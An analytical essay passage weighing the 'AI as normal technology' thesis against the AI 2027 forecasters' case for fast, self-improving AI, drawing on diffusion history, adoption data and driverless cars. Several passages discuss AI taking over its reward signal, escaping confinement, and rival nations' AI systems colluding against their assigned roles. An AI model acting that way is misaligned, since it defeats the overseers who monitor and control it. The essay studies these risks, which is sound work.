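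Their main historical example is electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations opened soon afterwards, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. The economic historian Paul David pointed out this delay in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. Buteau writes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to supply half.

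The delay occurred because older factories were built around steam. A single engine turned all the machines through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the workshops on several floors around it. Owners could put electric motors wherever the work needed them, but only if they rebuilt the factory. *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, an essay from the design company IDEO, adds that owners had to change how they organised work, hired people and trained them, and that they learned how to do this only through long experiments in many industries.

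The comparison is good evidence that a useful technology can have small effects for decades. It is weaker evidence that AI will take as long, because an office worker can start using a chatbot without anyone rebuilding the office. A slow start also doesn't rule out fast change later. Once factories were ready for electricity, David linked the spread of electric motors to an acceleration of five percentage points in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Steam also started slowly, with gains only after 1830, according to work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts cited by the IMF (2025).

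### Time, control and resilience

Slow change would make a catastrophe less likely because small failures would come first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system would have to work reliably in minor roles before anybody trusted it with important ones, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail in those minor roles. Karnofsky worries about an AI that takes over its own reward signal, and he assumes that its makers might not notice the problem in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the long period of trial use would usually reveal it.

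Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to stay in control. As AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. They think companies will want this oversight because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Firms can audit a system before using it, monitor it, set limits that shut it down automatically, and give it access only to what its job requires, none of which requires the system to share human aims.

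Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, which is why limits on access matter in their argument. Modern people have almost the same genes as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. An AI could therefore be very intelligent and still achieve little if nobody gave it money, equipment or authority.

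For the dangers that remain, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand unexpected harm and recover from it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI. For example, restricting what AI can write to stop criminals using it for fraudulent emails would also block many honest uses, whereas spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan adds in his slides that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden, and that many defences against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments. Davidson and his colleagues had similar worries about coups.

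The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the outcome that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median but gives no probabilities, which limits how much it can reassure anyone who reasons about expected value. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology could still make it a priority if they saw a one-in-ten chance of something much faster, since those odds were enough for Karnofsky.

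### How much is in the word "normal"?

Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet transformative, but also normal. So they accept that AI may be transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, which uses electricity as the standard. Karnofsky's standard is much higher, but his definition does not include speed. AI that took fifty years to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did would meet his definition and still fit what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan's slides compare the coming change in people's jobs to the industrial revolution.

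Some readers think the label "normal technology" is misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to an interview in which Narayanan described a foreseeable future where company heads might hand most of their big decisions to AI, and questions what is normal about that. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that the effects might arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

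In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that the title "AI as Normal Technology" had misled people and that "AI as Technology" might have been more accurate. They restated their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects an increase in AI's abilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They called this a very weak claim, which many readers found almost too obvious to state.

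The restatement is easier to defend than the original essay, but it leaves out how long the steps will take, which matters most for catastrophe. Even many steps can happen quickly. Almost everyone in the AI-risk community could agree that AI does no harm until somebody runs it, and still expect the later steps to take months. The disagreement is over whether those steps will take months or decades.

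### The reply from the AI 2027 group

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, answered the essay later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and emerge able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor thought impossible.

The group objected that the essay's account of diffusion looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest would determine how fast AI spreads. To use the sepsis tool, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its computers and train its doctors, whereas any doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. In one study, 76% of the doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group thought AI had spread this way because it is general and somewhat humanlike, so people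 can fit it into their work much as they would a junior colleague.

These figures show that people can bypass slow institutions, but they count everyone who has used AI and don't measure how much it does. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about AI acting in dangerous settings without a person making the decisions, so widespread informal use doesn't contradict it.

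The group also argued that few adopters matter much. In *AI 2027*, the ones that do are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that adoption there is quick. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

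On limits to the speed of change, the group pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours of practice. This would mean that driverless cars took decades because present AI learns inefficiently, which better AI could change. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison, because learners steer correctly through a corner without anyone explaining how. Evolution may have already given them the necessary reflexes. If so, the hours of practice only complete a much longer process, and AI might need far more data to learn the same skill.

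Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The group agreed that there would be no such moment, but added that gradual growth can still be extremely fast. This part of the disagreement is mostly about speed, as it was between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

A more important disagreement is about the limits of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits what anyone can achieve in such tasks. The group saw no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Before the 1980s, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters, but researchers later found individuals who did better, and then teams that did better still. The disagreement affects how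 fast society could change because the group expects superintelligent AI to help remove the obstacles in its way, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. If it cannot persuade people much better than a good lobbyist, those obstacles may stay.

### Disasters that need no diffusion

An economy changes when millions of people change how they work, but a single AI system or user may be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, the slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals would give little protection.

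Suppose 1,000 groups have AI able to help design a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of using it to design one. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% in a year (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 63% in a decade. A thousand groups would be too few to show up in any survey of AI use. Limiting the technology to ten groups would reduce the yearly chance to 0.1%, which is the main argument for nonproliferation.

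The danger may also come from the AI system itself. The company in *AI 2027* uses its best AI internally, so the AI can become dangerous before the public adopts it or regulators see it fail in minor roles.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it. Many of the limits on a system lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain materials, produce the pathogen and spread it, and each step gives others a chance to intervene. An AI confined to a company's computers likewise needs a way out, and then money, equipment or human help. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly apply this argument to self-improving AI.

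The response works well where an attack needs many steps and defenders control some of them. But defences have to diffuse too, and the slow diffusion that delays AI's benefits can also delay protection from it. An attacker who adopts AI in a week may face institutions that take years to respond. Even if 95% of a country's 1,000 hospitals install protection against a new kind of cyberattack within a year, 50 remain vulnerable. Resilience would still limit the damage from an attack on those 50, since patients could go to other hospitals. A pandemic is harder to contain because the harm spreads by itself.

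The AI Futures Project warned that if nobody knows how to make AI share human aims, the defenders' AI may be as untrustworthy as the attackers'. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems ignore their assigned roles and make a deal with each other. The group accepted that auditing and monitoring are useful while AI is about as capable as people. But it compared a hostile superintelligence to a foreign spy agency, against which ordinary computer security is not enough.

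Whether this comparison is fair depends on how clever AI becomes and how soon. But even for weaker systems, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has a gap because it excludes military AI, which they said involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. Armies have strong reasons to adopt weapons before their rivals do, and they may give AI authority that companies would withhold.

### Use by individuals and inside firms

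People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. About 20% used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models went on sale. But computers were expensive, while anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free.

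People also used AI for only a small share of their working time. According to the same survey, they used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours in August 2024, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers. The resulting gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that AI made the hours people spent using it about 25% more productive. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of influence. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, the rates resembled what four popular AI models suggested when asked for a formula. The government denied using AI, so the example is unproven, but a single conversation with an AI could in principle affect world trade.

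By late 2025, 21% of American workers told the Pew Research Center that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The share will pass half in about six years if it keeps rising by five points a year, or in a little over three if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half the power in factories. This comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because Pew counts workers who use AI for even one email a week, whereas David measured the share of factory power that came from electricity.

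The use of AI inside firms varies greatly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most software developers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match human experts in research often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospital routines. That delay is long compared with the pace at which AI models improve, but it is still years rather than decades. Fully reorganising medicine would take longer, as reorganising factories did.

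The case of radiology suggests that what AI can do may not alone determine what happens to a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a list of tasks. Hinton's forecast may also have been early, since demand for radiologists could fall once hospitals trust AI to report on scans on its own.

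Firms have so far gained less than the speed of adoption might suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered a November study from a long-running Stanford project under the headline that AI "is not yet paying its way". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, concludes that the evidence is mixed. Unprecedentedly fast uptake suggests that barriers are weak, but the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy could mean that integration is slow, or that AI is on a "J-curve", in which productivity gains stay hidden while firms reorganise and appear later.

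### The case of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test because the technology now works in many places, but a mistake can kill someone. When *Lab vs. Life* came out in 2025, Waymo still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow. In the spring of that year, its cars gave about 250,000 paid rides a week, which was a lot for a new technology but a very small share of American road traffic.

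The engineers also learned from everyday use what they still had to fix. *Lab vs. Life* mentions Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling, next to apartment buildings, and kept honking at one another in the middle of the night.

This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The failure was small and obvious to the neighbours, and Waymo had a chance to correct it before expanding to more places. Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a good safety record has not been enough for them to be used everywhere. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expect their use to remain limited in 2030 because of public resistance and the need for suitable roads and regulation.

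We can learn less about other dangers from self-driving cars. Anybody nearby can notice when a car goes wrong, and a state can order its operator to stop. Neither is true of an AI doing research inside a company, or of a copied model running on a criminal's computer. Self-driving cars also don't show how fast a rival country would move if it thought AI would decide a war.

### What Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now accept

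On 10 November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology". They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available.

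They also take self-improving AI seriously enough to study it. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. STABL plans regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of what self-improvement might do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran the first test, which the AI agents failed. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

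This departs less from Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier position than it may appear to. They said in 2025 that their argument would hold even if AI improved itself, and the founders of STABL still believe that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. The founders want a broad set of defences that includes making AI share human aims, and they call resilience the most neglected part today. The clearest change is in how much they think institutions must do. The 2025 essay denied that keeping control of AI required drastic policies, whereas the founding statement calls for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to AI. The two positions are compatible because the founders want to reform institutions, not restrict who may build AI.

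Two groups disagree with Kapoor and colleagues. One, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics, believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to adapt to them. On medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree but ask whether computer simulations and better regulation could speed up the trials.

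This is a problem for anyone who relies on bottlenecks for safety. The delays that hold back a cure also give people time to notice mistakes, so a reform that removes them makes both the benefits and some of the dangers arrive sooner. STABL hopes that stronger defences will make up for the lost time. That may work for medicines, where regulators can keep the safety checks and drop the paperwork, but removing delays makes the slow diffusion of the past a less reliable guide to the future.

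### What would count against each side

Both sides have made predictions that later evidence could undermine. The table lists observations, extrapolated from their arguments, that would each be hard for one side to explain.

| Subject | Against change over decades | Against sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI does open-ended research alone, and progress keeps accelerating | AI takes over most research tasks, but progress falls back to its old pace |
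| Limits of ability | AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections | AI far more capable than today's still does no better than those teams |
| Regulated work | hospitals and transport authorities let new kinds of AI act alone within a year or two | AI waits many years for permission even where it is much safer than people |
| Control | an AI system escapes its restrictions and does enormous harm before many people use it | companies and armies keep effective control of AI that is much cleverer than people |

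According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post, Narayanan has also said that a general assistant that worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would change his view. AI agents in December 2026 can do a day's software work but still fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Whether they meet his test depends on how general the assistant has to be.

The AI Futures Project forecasts self-improvement within two to ten years, a window that runs until 2035. A process that takes decades would barely have begun by then, so output growth and surveys of chatbot use are unlikely to settle the matter soon. It would be more informative to measure how long people take to let AI do a dangerous job alone once it can do that job reliably. In driving, the delay has already lasted several years.
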